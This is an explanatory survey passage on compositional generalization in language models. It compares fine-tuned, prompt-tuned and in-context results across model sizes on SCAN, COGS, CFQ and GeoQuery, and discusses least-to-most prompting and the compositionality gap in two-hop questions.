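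Orhan also finds that larger models benefit more from pre-training. A 3-billion-parameter T5 averaged 76% on the SCAN splits with pre-training and 3% without. Much of this gap arises because a network of that size learns very badly from a small set of commands alone. The comparison with T5-base, which averaged 65%, is more useful for choosing between pre-trained models. On COGS, the same step up in size raised the score from 83.3% to 84.1%.

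All the models pre-trained on text or code scored between 82 and 85% on COGS, just below the 86% a model would get by handling every word-level gap and nothing else. They may well have handled nearly all the word-level gaps and failed mainly on new sentence structures. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) describes a successor, SLOG, that adds 17 structural gaps, including relative clauses and questions, for this reason.

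Size might matter more for questions that people wrote than for artificial datasets such as SCAN and COGS. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) compared T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, with the 3-billion-parameter version. On GeoQuery, the larger model did slightly worse on all three compositional splits. With new query templates, for example, it scored 83.1%, while T5-base scored 87.0%. On Spider, a set of questions about many databases, the larger model beat T5-base by 3.6 points on a random split and by between 5 and 9 points on the compositional ones.

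Spider is the best early evidence that a larger fine-tuned model can be better at recombination, but it also tests how well the model matches the words of a question to the names of tables and columns in the database. This matching is the main difficulty in the version of Spider that uses unfamiliar databases, where the larger model scored 13 points higher. Better matching probably also explains some of the larger model's advantage on new combinations.

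### From 60 million to 540 billion parameters

Qiu and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger models and to prompt tuning and in-context learning. They fine-tuned five T5 models, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion. They prompt-tuned the same five T5 models, each with a learned prefix 100 positions long. For in-context learning, they used PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A search program picked the training examples most similar to each test question and put as many into the prompt as would fit in 1,920 tokens. More than 50 examples fit for COGS, but only 12 to 15 for CFQ, whose queries are long.

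Each table cell gives the exact-match accuracy, in percent, of the smallest model and then the largest. MCD1 and MCD3 are two of CFQ's three high-divergence splits. The GeoQuery rows for new templates and new compounds each show an average over three splits.

| Test | Fine-tuned T5, 60M → 11B | Fine-tuned PaLM, 8B → 62B | Prompt-tuned T5, 60M → 11B | In-context PaLM, 8B → 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
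| COGS | 88.7 → 89.8 | 90.6 → 93.6 | 66.1 → 89.5 | 32.1 → 58.8 |
| CFQ, MCD1 | 55.9 → 55.5 | 62.0 → 79.2 | 0.0 → 66.9 | 1.0 → 10.5 |
| CFQ, MCD3 | 13.4 → 29.8 | 19.1 → 41.4 | 0.0 → 19.6 | 1.3 → 9.5 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 82.5 → 82.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 68.6 → 87.7 | 30.0 → 76.6 |
| GeoQuery, new compounds | 68.3 → 67.6 | 69.6 → 72.7 | 55.0 → 81.2 | 42.5 → 63.6 |
| GeoQuery, length | 40.3 → 38.5 | 43.6 → 44.2 | 32.1 → 41.5 | 28.8 → 57.9 |
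| SMCalFlow-CS, both skills (32 training examples) | 58.6 → 59.2 | 46.4 → 51.1 | 0.0 → 23.6 | 2.5 → 11.7 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, length | 50.6 → 56.7 | 59.4 → 57.5 | 1.7 → 59.4 | 3.3 → 13.9 |

The fine-tuned models gained little or nothing from size, except on CFQ. Qiu and colleagues call the scaling curves flat or negative. "Flat" is the safer word because each GeoQuery split has about 330 test questions and they ran each experiment once, so a difference of four or five points could be chance. They also chose the training settings using smaller models, which may have put the largest at a slight disadvantage.

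CFQ is the clear exception. PaLM gained 17 points on MCD1 and 22 on MCD3 when scaled from 8 to 62 billion parameters. T5 also improved on MCD3, though its 3-billion-parameter version did better than the largest. CFQ has by far the most training examples, nearly 96,000 compared with about 440 for a GeoQuery split, so large models may need many fine-tuning examples to benefit from their size. When Qiu and colleagues cut CFQ's training set to 1,000 examples, the fine-tuned models' scores fell sharply, and larger T5 models did worse than smaller ones even on the random split.

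The models had plenty of room to improve on the compositional splits, so the flat curves there are informative. When the researchers inspected a sample of questions that every model got wrong, they attributed only about 15% of the errors on GeoQuery and 10% on SMCalFlow-CS to ambiguous annotations or similar flaws in the data. On ordinary test questions, even T5-small was already near the maximum, with 100% on COGS's in-distribution test and 99% on CFQ's random split.

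With prompt tuning, accuracy rose with model size in almost every test. But the smallest model got nothing right even on CFQ's random split, which means that much of the improvement came from learning to do the task at all. Comparing the fine-tuned and prompt-tuned 11-billion-parameter models is fairer, because both did well on the random split, scoring 99.6% and 97.9% respectively. Prompt tuning was 11 points ahead on CFQ's MCD1 split and 14 points ahead on GeoQuery's new compounds. This suggests that adjusting all of a model's parameters can make it lose some of the flexibility it gained in pre-training.

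However, fine-tuning beat prompt tuning by 10 points on MCD3 and by a wide margin on SMCalFlow-CS, where prompt tuning got every two-skill request wrong when the training set had only eight of them. A short prefix may not be enough to teach a model to combine two skills from so few examples.

PaLM's in-context learning scores all rose as the model grew, often by a lot. Yet on most splits, PaLM with 540 billion parameters did worse than a fine-tuned model with about 60 million. A striking exception was GeoQuery's length split, where PaLM-540B got 58% right and no fine-tuned model got more than 44%. Fine-tuning on short answers seems to teach a model to give short answers more strongly than prompting with them does.

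The low in-context scores on CFQ only partly reflect failures to recombine. PaLM-540B got only 55% right on the random split, which required no new combinations, so it struggled with the task itself. The prompt and question together contained every symbol of the correct answer for only 77% of development questions from the high-divergence splits. For the rest, the model would have had to guess the missing names of database relations.

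### What larger models got wrong

Larger models wrote more grammatical output. Qiu and colleagues counted answers with unbalanced parentheses, and on most splits larger models produced fewer of them. Some errors in meaning also disappeared. When asked "how long is the longest river in the m0", the two smallest T5 models wrote a query that returned the river, while the three larger ones correctly asked for its length.

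At the same time, larger fine-tuned models became more likely to repeat what they had seen in training. On GeoQuery's compositional splits, they more often gave an answer identical to one in the training set. On SMCalFlow-CS, they more often used only one of the assistant's two skills. Given the request for a meeting "with my team", T5-small correctly added a step to look up who is on the team. T5-11B instead created an event titled "Team Meeting" without inviting anyone.

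T5-11B actually wrote `loc_2` instead of `traverse_2` in the question about rivers. In the training set for that split, `loc_2` follows "river" 51 times and `traverse_2` 4 times. Similarly, in 72% of the model's errors on the split, the three-symbol sequence it produced was more common in the training set than the correct one. Shaw and colleagues had seen signs of the same thing in T5-base. In about a quarter of its errors on a similar split, it first went wrong at a symbol that had never followed the previous two in training.

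This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted for networks that learn by association, but the evidence concerns fine-tuning more than pre-training. A GeoQuery training set has only a few hundred questions, so a model with 11 billion parameters can easily learn accidental regularities along with the real ones. With prompt tuning and in-context learning, larger models were no more likely than smaller ones to copy whole answers or fail to combine skills, and they tended to be less biased toward common sequences.

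On the length splits, every model's answers were too short on average. On GeoQuery, the effect of model size again differed between fine-tuning and the other methods. Larger fine-tuned T5 models gave shorter answers, while larger PaLM models using in-context learning and larger prompt-tuned models gave longer ones.

### How the answer format and the exemplars affect the score

Some errors had more to do with notation than with recombination. A question such as "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" needs four separate clauses in SPARQL, one for each pairing of a director with a film. Furrer and colleagues let the model write the more compact

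`{M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}`

and used a program to expand it afterward. With T5-11B this raised the CFQ score by only about one point, well within the margin of error. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) reports that a later method of this kind doubled accuracy on CFQ's high-divergence splits.

Qiu and colleagues found that missing clauses accounted for more than 60% of the errors that fine-tuned and prompt-tuned models made on CFQ. A compact format largely removed these errors. The improvement was similar across model sizes on both CFQ and COGS, so the format does not explain the flat curves.

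Notation hurt in-context learning more. COGS formulas treat "a boy", "the boy" and "James" differently. Fine-tuned models learned the distinction easily, but PaLM often got it wrong even with many examples of each in its prompt. These errors lowered its score by 29 points, which is about the gap between PaLM-540B's 59% on COGS and the fine-tuned models' scores. A large part of that gap therefore had little to do with whether the model could combine the parts of a sentence.

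In-context scores also depend heavily on which exemplars are in the prompt. For "Schedule a meeting with my manager", an ordinary search might return "Schedule a meeting with Alex", which is similar but doesn't show the model how to look up a manager. "Who is my manager" is more useful because it does show this, even though it is less similar. On the two-skill requests in the development set, PaLM-540B got 1.4% right with exemplars chosen by comparing sentence representations from another language model, and 9.5% with keyword search. When Qiu and colleagues used the correct answer to find exemplars that shared pieces of it, PaLM scored 43.5%.

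That last method has no practical use because it requires already having the correct answer. It was meant to estimate how well PaLM might do with ideal exemplars. The improvement came only partly from supplying missing symbols. Among requests for which the prompt contained every necessary symbol, accuracy was 16% with keyword search and 44% with the best method, so seeing the symbols already partly combined also helped. But a prompt that contains more of the combination leaves less for the model to recombine itself.

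### The relative generalization gap

Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022) reached what sounds like a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*. They tested models from the OPT, BLOOM, CodeGen and Codex families on CFQ, SCAN and GeoQuery, using only in-context learning with 1 to 10 exemplars. OPT was pre-trained on natural language, and the other three were also trained on code.

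They were interested in how much of its ordinary performance a model loses when it has to handle new combinations. To measure this, they divided each dataset into its usual training and test sets and tried all four pairings of exemplars and questions. In two pairings, the exemplars and the questions come from the same set, and the average of these two accuracies is the in-distribution score, ID. In the other two they come from different sets, and the average is the out-of-distribution score, OOD. The relative generalization gap is

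`(ID − OOD) / ID`

Suppose a model gets 50% and 70% right when exemplars and questions come from the same set, and 40% and 50% right when they don't. Then ID is 60, OOD is 45, and the gap is 15/60, or 0.25, so the model loses a quarter of its ID accuracy. With all four pairings, each average includes questions from both sets, so the gap cannot arise just because one set has harder questions.

On GeoQuery, when the sets differed in their query templates, the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores shrank as models grew in all four families. The models trained on code tended to have higher out-of-distribution scores and smaller gaps. On CFQ and SCAN, Codex was the only family to get more than 1% right, even with exemplars from the same set as the questions, so there was little to compare. The larger Codex model scored about 16% out of distribution on SCAN and the smaller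 one 2%, but their relative gaps were similar.

Codex may have done better than the other models because its two models were the largest in the study, or because training on code helped with formal outputs. Code cannot be the whole reason, since CodeGen was also trained on it and still scored close to zero. The test data may also have been in Codex's training data.

Qiu and colleagues found that scale did little for recombination in fine-tuned models, which Hosseini and colleagues did not test. Both studies found that in-context learning improved with model size, so their results mostly agree. Qiu and colleagues reported accuracy rather than relative gaps, but we can estimate the gaps from their figures by treating the standard or random split as ID and a compositional split as OOD. On GeoQuery's new templates, PaLM's gap falls from 52% at 8 billion parameters to 12% at 540 billion. Fine-tuned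 T5's gap stays at about 10% as the model grows.

A model's relative gap can shrink while the model remains poor at recombination. On CFQ, PaLM-8B got 15.3% right on the random split and 1.0% on MCD1, a relative gap of 93%. PaLM-540B got 55.0% and 10.5%, a relative gap of 81%. But the difference in accuracy tripled, from 14 to 44 percentage points, and the larger model still failed on about nine out of ten new combinations. The relative gap is most informative when the in-distribution score is already high, as on GeoQuery, because when that score is low, the gap describes the few questions a model can answer at all.

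The two studies also chose exemplars differently. Hosseini and colleagues selected them to cover all the words in the question and all the symbols in the correct answer. With ten exemplars, the prompt contained every one of these words and symbols. This is a fairer test of recombination, because a model can't fail for lack of a symbol. But it also makes the scores higher than a user could expect, since selecting the exemplars again requires knowing the answer.

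### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuned models have since improved a lot on some of these test sets and hardly at all on others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 (7 billion), both released in 2024.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
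| CFQ, MCD1 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| CFQ, average of three high-divergence splits | 81.1 | 78.7 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 82.1 |
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 28.2 |

Progress has been greatest on CFQ. Fine-tuned PaLM-62B had averaged about 53% on the same three splits, so a model an eighth of its size now does much better. Greater size can't explain that improvement. The newer models had different pre-training text, and Fu and Liu used versions already post-trained to follow instructions. Either difference might be responsible, as might earlier exposure to CFQ, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

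On COGS, both models still score below the 86% that a model would get by handling only the word-level gaps. On SCAN's length split, they score below the 21% that Lake and Baroni got in 2017 from a small network with no pre-training. The failure is less complete than the exact-match scores suggest. After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, Llama's answers matched the correct pattern of actions at 92% of positions, but only 23% of whole answers were right.

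Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning on this split came from correct answers that the fine-tuned model could already produce but rarely did. When Fu and Liu sampled ten answers per command from the model that had only been fine-tuned, at least one was correct for 23.8% of commands, compared with 24.4% after reinforcement learning. On CFQ and GeoQuery, the fine-tuned model's wrong answers also contained more of the sequences that were common in training than the reinforcement-learned model's did, so newer models still show the copying seen in T5.

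Recent evidence on direct answers from a prompt is scarcer. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested GPT-4o on several of these tasks, including MiniSCAN, a miniature version of SCAN. When GPT-4o answered directly, it got at most 36% of MiniSCAN right, though it did better than the less capable GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far more capable models have replaced it, so its score is a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would do.

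Specialized methods have long had nearly perfect scores on SCAN and COGS. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* notes that they need either extra training data, which probably means longer training, or drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work at scale beyond these tests. Shaw and colleagues had the second problem with their own system, which infers grammar rules from the training examples and applies them. It scored perfectly on every SCAN split, including length, but answered barely 1% of the questions correctly on Spider's random split, compared with 82% for T5-base. When they used T5 to answer whatever the grammar could not, the combined system kept the perfect SCAN scores and raised T5-base's score on GeoQuery's length split from 39% to 52%, but it did no better than T5 alone on Spider.

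## Did prompts that break a problem into steps remove the failures?

PaLM-540B got only about a tenth of CFQ's new combinations right when it had to turn each question into a database query in one step. In 2022, researchers began writing prompts that made models work through such problems in stages, and scores on SCAN, CFQ and COGS rose to 95% or more. The prompts didn't change any model's parameters, so these results fit the more generous reading of "pre-training alone". How far they show that the model itself can generalize depends on what the researchers put into the prompts.

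The simpler technique is chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. The examples in the prompt include the working as well as the answer. If the task is to join the last letters of a list of words, an ordinary example shows only that "think, machine" gives "ke". A chain-of-thought example gives the steps before the answer: "think" ends in "k", "machine" ends in "e", and joining the two letters gives "ke". The model then writes out similar working for a new list.

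Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that chain-of-thought prompting often does badly on problems harder than the examples in the prompt. Their alternative, least-to-most prompting, has two stages. The model first breaks the problem into simpler subproblems, following examples that show how. It then solves them in order, starting with the easiest and ending with the original problem, and each new prompt includes the answers so far.

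### One SCAN command, step by step

For SCAN, Zhou and colleagues wrote eight exemplars that break commands up and 14 that translate commands into actions. One command they tested was "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right", where "jump around left" means turning left and jumping, four times over. The whole command takes 27 actions, which is long enough for the length split's test set.

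In the first stage, the model wrote that "jump around left thrice" can be solved by first solving "jump left" and "jump around left", and that "walk opposite right" can be solved directly. It then translated the pieces one at a time.

| Subproblem | The model's translation |
|---|---|
| jump left | `"TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP"` |
| jump around left | `("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4` |
| jump around left thrice | `("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4 * 3` |
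| walk opposite right | `"TURN_RIGHT" * 2 + "WALK"` |
| the whole command | `("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4 * 3 + "TURN_RIGHT" * 2 + "WALK"` |

Each line needs only one new operation. When the model reaches "thrice", the translation of "jump around left" is already in its prompt, so it only has to add `* 3`. An ordinary program then expands the last line into the 27 actions.

Zhou and colleagues tested three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family on the length split. The table gives the percentage of commands each model got right. The figures for text-davinci-002 come from a random sample of 100 commands.

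| Kind of prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |
| Chain of thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Standard | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |

All three kinds of prompt used the compact notation, so it can't explain the success of least-to-most prompting. It does let the model avoid writing very long answers, which earlier networks tended to end too soon.

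Chain of thought did no better than standard prompting, even though its prompt contained the same 14 worked translations as the least-to-most prompt. The failures that Zhou and colleagues print suggest why. Given "run around left thrice and run left twice", code-davinci-002 correctly divided the command at "and", but then translated "run around left thrice" in a single step, as three repetitions instead of twelve. None of the 14 translations combines "around" with "thrice", and nothing in the prompt indicated that the model should deal with "around" first.

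With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 made only 13 mistakes on the whole test set. In seven it treated "after" as "and", carrying out the two halves of the command in the wrong order. In the other six it miscounted when "twice" or "thrice" followed "around", for example repeating an action nine times instead of twelve. It never broke a command up wrongly. The weaker code-davinci-001 made that error in seven of the 20 failures that Zhou and colleagues examined, and it sometimes miscopied its own earlier answers. Most of text-davinci-002's failures also involved "twice" or "thrice" after "around".

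### Joining letters from longer lists

Last-letter concatenation, the "think, machine" task, tests whether the method works on lists longer than those in the prompt. The prompt's examples had two or three words, and the test lists had four to twelve. With least-to-most prompting, the model answers for the first two words, then adds the third word's last letter to that answer, and so on. These are code-davinci-002's scores, in percent.

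| Words in the list | Standard prompting | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

Least-to-most prompting greatly reduced the effect of length but didn't remove it. If errors are independent, its scores imply that the model got each step right about 97 or 98% of the time, however long the list was. For chain of thought, the same calculation gives an accuracy per word that falls from about 96% on four-word lists to 91% on twelve-word lists.

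The models rarely got a word's last letter wrong. They usually made mistakes when joining the letters, by dropping or adding one. In one chain-of-thought answer, code-davinci-002 correctly found "n", "e", "s" and "n", and then joined them as "ness".

Chain-of-thought prompting scored lower than least-to-most prompting even with a longer prompt. On twelve-word lists, it reached 38.4% with eight exemplars, while least-to-most prompting reached 74.0% with two exemplars and about a fifth as much text. The choice of model mattered more than the length of the prompt. Even with four least-to-most exemplars, code-davinci-001 got 19.6% of four-word lists right and almost none of the twelve-word lists.

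### Why CFQ and COGS needed more

SCAN commands are unusually easy to break into steps because the eight words that modify or connect actions always apply in the same order, much like the operations in arithmetic. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why the method would not carry over directly to CFQ and COGS.

The sentences in CFQ and COGS are harder to break up because they contain passives, relative clauses and lists, so dividing them correctly requires grammatical analysis. The model also needs more information than fits in one prompt. CFQ uses more than 50 names of types and relations from a database, and a model can't guess these without seeing them. COGS has hundreds of verbs, and the subject's role depends on the verb. In "A boy ate" the boy is the agent, the one who acts, but in "A bell broke" the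 bell is the theme, the thing affected. The translation of a phrase can also depend on the rest of the sentence. "Walk twice" always means `WALK WALK`, but "a art director" [sic] in CFQ may translate to a statement about someone's profession in one question and about their work on a particular film in another.

Dynamic least-to-most prompting begins with a series of prompts that make the model analyze the sentence. For example, one CFQ question asks for a film editor influenced both by a cinematographer who wrote three films and by another film's editor. The model first marks the noun phrases, and placeholders replace them, leaving "Which N1 was influenced by N2 that wrote N3 and influenced by N4". In response to further prompts, it identifies the relative clause, the verb phrases and the parts of speech. A short program then combines the results into a tree showing how the parts of the sentence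 fit together.

Next, a program uses the tree to choose examples for the prompt. For CFQ, it searches 1,000 questions drawn at random from the training set, about 1% of it, and picks between four and 35 whose trees share parts with the new question's tree. It looks for questions with a similar overall structure and for questions that contain each word of the new one, preferably in a similar position.

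The model then answers a series of increasingly complex questions. It starts with "Which film editor was influenced by a cinematographer", adds that the cinematographer wrote one film, and then adds the other two films one at a time. It translates the part about the other film's editor separately, then combines the two translations. Complete questions give the model the context it needs to translate each phrase correctly, which isolated phrases would not.

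With this method, code-davinci-002 averaged 95.0% on CFQ's three high-divergence splits, compared with 90.9% for the best previous system, a specialized design trained on the full training set. On COGS, it scored 99.2%, using 28 fixed exemplars and a pool of 89 training examples. The COGS test used the simplified notation without variables. A program also added any missing closing parentheses; without that correction, the score would have been 97.8%.

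### Did the prompts elicit the ability or supply it?

The headline scores are compatible with two explanations. Pre-training may have already given these models the ability to recombine what they know, and earlier prompts failed to elicit it. Alternatively, the researchers may have done the hard part themselves, by working out the grammar and how to take a sentence apart, and left the model to fill in the rest. Deciding between these explanations depends on the details of the prompts.

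The SCAN prompt contains much of the grammar. Zhou and colleagues chose its 14 translations to cover the full meaning of SCAN's commands, including "around", "opposite", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The prompt also includes combinations that SCAN's training sets deliberately leave out. For instance, it contains "jump left" and "jump right thrice", although the "add jump" split is supposed to show "jump" only on its own. Zhou and colleagues report the same accuracy on every split, but with a fixed prompt like this, the splits no longer test what their designers intended.

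The length split has a similar problem, since its training set leaves out phrases like "walk around left thrice". One of the eight exemplars for breaking up commands is "look around right thrice and walk", which takes 25 actions and so belongs in the test set. The prompt doesn't include its translation, but it shows that "look around right" should come before "look around right thrice", the step that chain of thought tended to miss.

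Still, the prompt can't fully explain code-davinci-002's performance. With the same exemplars, code-davinci-001 reached only 61%, and code-davinci-002 had to apply them to almost 4,000 commands, nearly all of them absent from the prompt. It did follow the exemplars closely enough to copy a mistake from one of them. The worked example for "walk around left" says that the output of "walk around left" is repeated four times, when it should say "walk left". The model made the same mistake in its working for "jump around left", but it wrote the correct phrase for "run around right" and "look around left". At least some of the time, then, it was evidently doing more than substituting words into a template.

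COGS provides the best evidence that the researchers supplied the ability, because the prompts cover the three kinds of structure missing from its training set. One of the fixed exemplars is, in effect, "a song in the camera ate the atom" with its correct formula, although the training set never has a phrase like "in the camera" in a subject. Another sentence, used to teach the model to break up clauses, begins "Joe liked that Fred thought that a girl confessed that" and continues to twelve levels, far beyond the training set's two. However, that exemplar shows only how to remove the outermost clause, and the exemplars that include formulas never go beyond two levels. A program repeats the removal until no clauses are left, so the model never has to handle deep nesting all at once. The 99.2% result shows that the model can apply these structures reliably once it has seen them, which is easier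 than the original COGS task.

CFQ is a fairer test because most of the exemplars with answers come from the split's own training set, so the model still faces new combinations, though it has help breaking them up. Drozdov and colleagues measured how much this help contributed by adding it in stages on 100 development questions.

| What the prompt contains | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
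| Exemplars chosen using the tree | 55 |
| The same, with brackets showing the structure of each sentence | 67 |
| The same, with subproblems solved in order | 83 |
| The same, with worked examples of the simplest questions | 99 |

With the brackets alone, the model still got a third of the questions wrong, which suggests that it lacked more than the structure of the sentence. Solving the questions step by step reduced the errors and eliminated one kind entirely: missing clauses, which had also been common in fine-tuned models' answers to CFQ. This supports the first reading to some extent, since the model could make each combination but not many at once. Writing out the steps gave it something like the pencil and paper that Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed people.

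The comparison with simpler prompts also shows that breaking up the question accounts for only part of the improvement over PaLM. On 500 questions from one CFQ split, ordinary exemplars gave 80.8%, chain of thought 87.2% and dynamic least-to-most prompting 94.4%. PaLM-540B had scored 10.5% on the same split with ordinary exemplars. The two experiments differ in several ways. Drozdov and colleagues spent about an hour rewriting 52 database names by hand, changing `ns:film.film_art_director.films_art_directed` to `art_directed`, for instance. They removed redundant clauses, accepted some harmless variations in the answers, and took a vote among 16 answers for each question when using the simpler prompts. Their model was also trained on code. They do not report how much each change contributed, but together the changes seem to have improved the score far more than breaking up the questions did.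 Much of PaLM's failure therefore probably had causes other than an inability to recombine.

Memorization is an unlikely explanation for the high scores. When Drozdov and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 only an instruction to translate English into SPARQL, it produced plausible queries, but none were correct. This is weak evidence on its own, because the prompt had no exemplars showing which names CFQ uses. A better argument is that many of the intermediate questions in the least-to-most method don't occur in the dataset, so the model couldn't have memorized their answers.

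It is also uncertain whether pre-training produced this success. Drozdov and colleagues describe code-davinci-002 as a version of InstructGPT, a model post-trained to follow instructions, with further training on code. OpenAI's documentation later listed it as a base model. If the documentation is right, the results show that a pre-trained model can combine parts very reliably when someone else has decided how to divide the work. The SCAN and COGS tests described here do not show that the model can divide the work itself.

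### When the model has to find the steps

School arithmetic problems are a better test of whether a model can divide a problem into steps itself, because there is no fixed grammar for a prompt to supply. Zhou and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 a single worked problem, broken into two questions, and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of word problems that need different numbers of steps. Least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% overall, compared with 60.9% for chain of thought. On problems with at least five steps, the scores were 45.2% and 39.1%, while chain of thought was slightly ahead on two-step problems.

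This gain is much smaller than the one on SCAN, apparently because the model had trouble dividing the problems up. When Zhou and colleagues divided them by hand, the model could solve almost every problem it had failed. They remark that someone who knows how to break a problem into manageable parts has essentially solved it, which nearly concedes the second reading for problems of this kind. They also found that a prompt for breaking up arithmetic problems does not help with a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which needs a different kind of breakdown. A general ability to break problems down should not depend so much on examples from the same subject.

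A model can write useful steps with less guidance when the problems resemble its exemplars. To prepare chain-of-thought prompts for CFQ, Drozdov and colleagues worked through five questions by hand and had code-davinci-002 write out the steps for the 1,000 training questions in the pool. They kept the 884 solutions that led to the correct query and used them as exemplars. With these exemplars, chain of thought reached 87.2% on the new combinations. The model wrote most of the worked steps itself, but the researchers had chosen their form and could check each result against a known answer.

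Later models have had less success when the prompt doesn't show them how to divide the problem. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles in which colored shapes on a 10 × 10 grid move or change according to hidden rules. In one puzzle, objects of a certain shape rotate, objects of a certain color move one cell to the right, and objects that share the grid with a particular neighbor grow to the left. The prompt contains twelve examples, two for each rule alone and two for each pair of rules. From these, the model must identify the rules and decide how to combine them to work out what happens to an object to which all three apply.

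GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini all failed to do this systematically. A network with only 5.7 million parameters did much better, and matched an 8-billion-parameter language model that had used extra training at test time to win a 2024 competition on similar puzzles. The small network had trained on almost 83,000 puzzles whose rules kept changing, so it had to infer the rules from the examples each time instead of memorizing them. Its training did not include the final combinations in the test. Its success shows the value of training on recombination, but it was a specialized network compared with general-purpose models that had no such training.

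The failures of the larger models are harder to interpret. The prompts presented the grids as arrays of numbers. Mondorf and colleagues also tried adding images, but even then a model might understand the rules and misjudge where a rotated shape should go. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Only o3-mini had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and the researchers ran it at its low reasoning setting.

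## Can a pre-trained model combine two facts it already knows?

A model can fail at a puzzle or a long arithmetic problem for many reasons, so some researchers study the smallest combination, a two-hop question. Answering one requires looking up a fact and using it to look up a second. For example, to say when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, a model has to know that John Boyne wrote the book and that he was born in 1971. By also asking for each fact separately, researchers can tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or has trouble combining it.

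### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of multi-step questions that a model gets wrong, out of those whose separate steps it answers correctly. Suppose we ask two models ten two-hop questions and the twenty single-hop questions that make them up.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both separate facts right | 4 questions | 8 questions |
| Combined question also right | 1 | 4 |
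| Combined question wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Compositionality gap | 3/4, or 75% | 4/8, or 50% |

The larger model gets four times as many combined questions right. Knowing more facts would by itself have doubled its score, and the smaller gap doubled it again.

The gap can understate progress because it is measured on different questions for each model. The larger model here might have correctly answered all four questions whose facts both models know and failed the four that involve more obscure facts. Its gap would then be zero on the questions where the two models can be compared directly.

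### Does the gap close as models grow?

According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, Ofir Press and colleagues reported in 2022 that the GPT-3 models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall separately. Their test used two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested newer models on 18 tasks, which include arithmetic and translation as well as facts. One task turns a word into its opposite and then into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". Another adds 100 to a number and doubles the result. The prompt gives ten examples that show only inputs and final answers, and the model has to complete an eleventh. Depending on the task, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the questions when it could do each step separately.

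To compare a wider range of models, they used four of the tasks, with 100 questions each.

| Models compared | Compositionality gap (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 405B | 72 → 39 |
| OLMo 2, 1B → 32B | 74 → 49 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 49 → 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 41 → 31 |

Larger models clearly did better, but the gains diminished with size. Llama 3's gap did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because only the larger model had been instruction-tuned, but OLMo 2's improvement also slowed as size increased.

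Part of the gap may arise because the prompt doesn't name the task. A model given 922 and 2,044 as an example has to infer the rule as well as apply it, and a two-step rule is harder to infer than a one-step rule. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters came much closer to closing it.

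The last two rows compare ordinary models with reasoning models of the same generation. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. Once a model has written down "authentic", only a one-step question remains, so these smaller gaps are weak evidence about what pre-training provides. The gaps may be smaller because reinforcement learning taught the models to write such steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick are reluctant to explain o4-mini's large improvement, because OpenAI has not published the model and it can also use external tools.

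### Two routes to an answer

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly and may still have skipped the middle step. To check for that step, Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Like all the models in their study, it is a Transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. The logit lens decodes the numbers at a middle layer as if they came from the last one, which shows how highly each word ranks at that point. Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word in Spanish, and the answer is "auténtico". If "authentic" ranks high in an earlier layer than "auténtico" does, the model probably found the opposite first and then translated it.

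In the translation task, the result of the middle step appeared during the model's computation. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, however, the director's name never appeared. Even similar tasks left different traces, such as adding 10 and doubling compared with adding 100 and doubling. Of the individual questions, 82% showed either a clear sign of the middle step or almost none.

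Whether a middle step was visible had little to do with whether the answer was right. Models often got the right answer with no visible middle step, and in some tasks the middle step was just as visible when the final answer was wrong. So a model can identify who wrote a book and still fail to use that name to find the writer's birth year.

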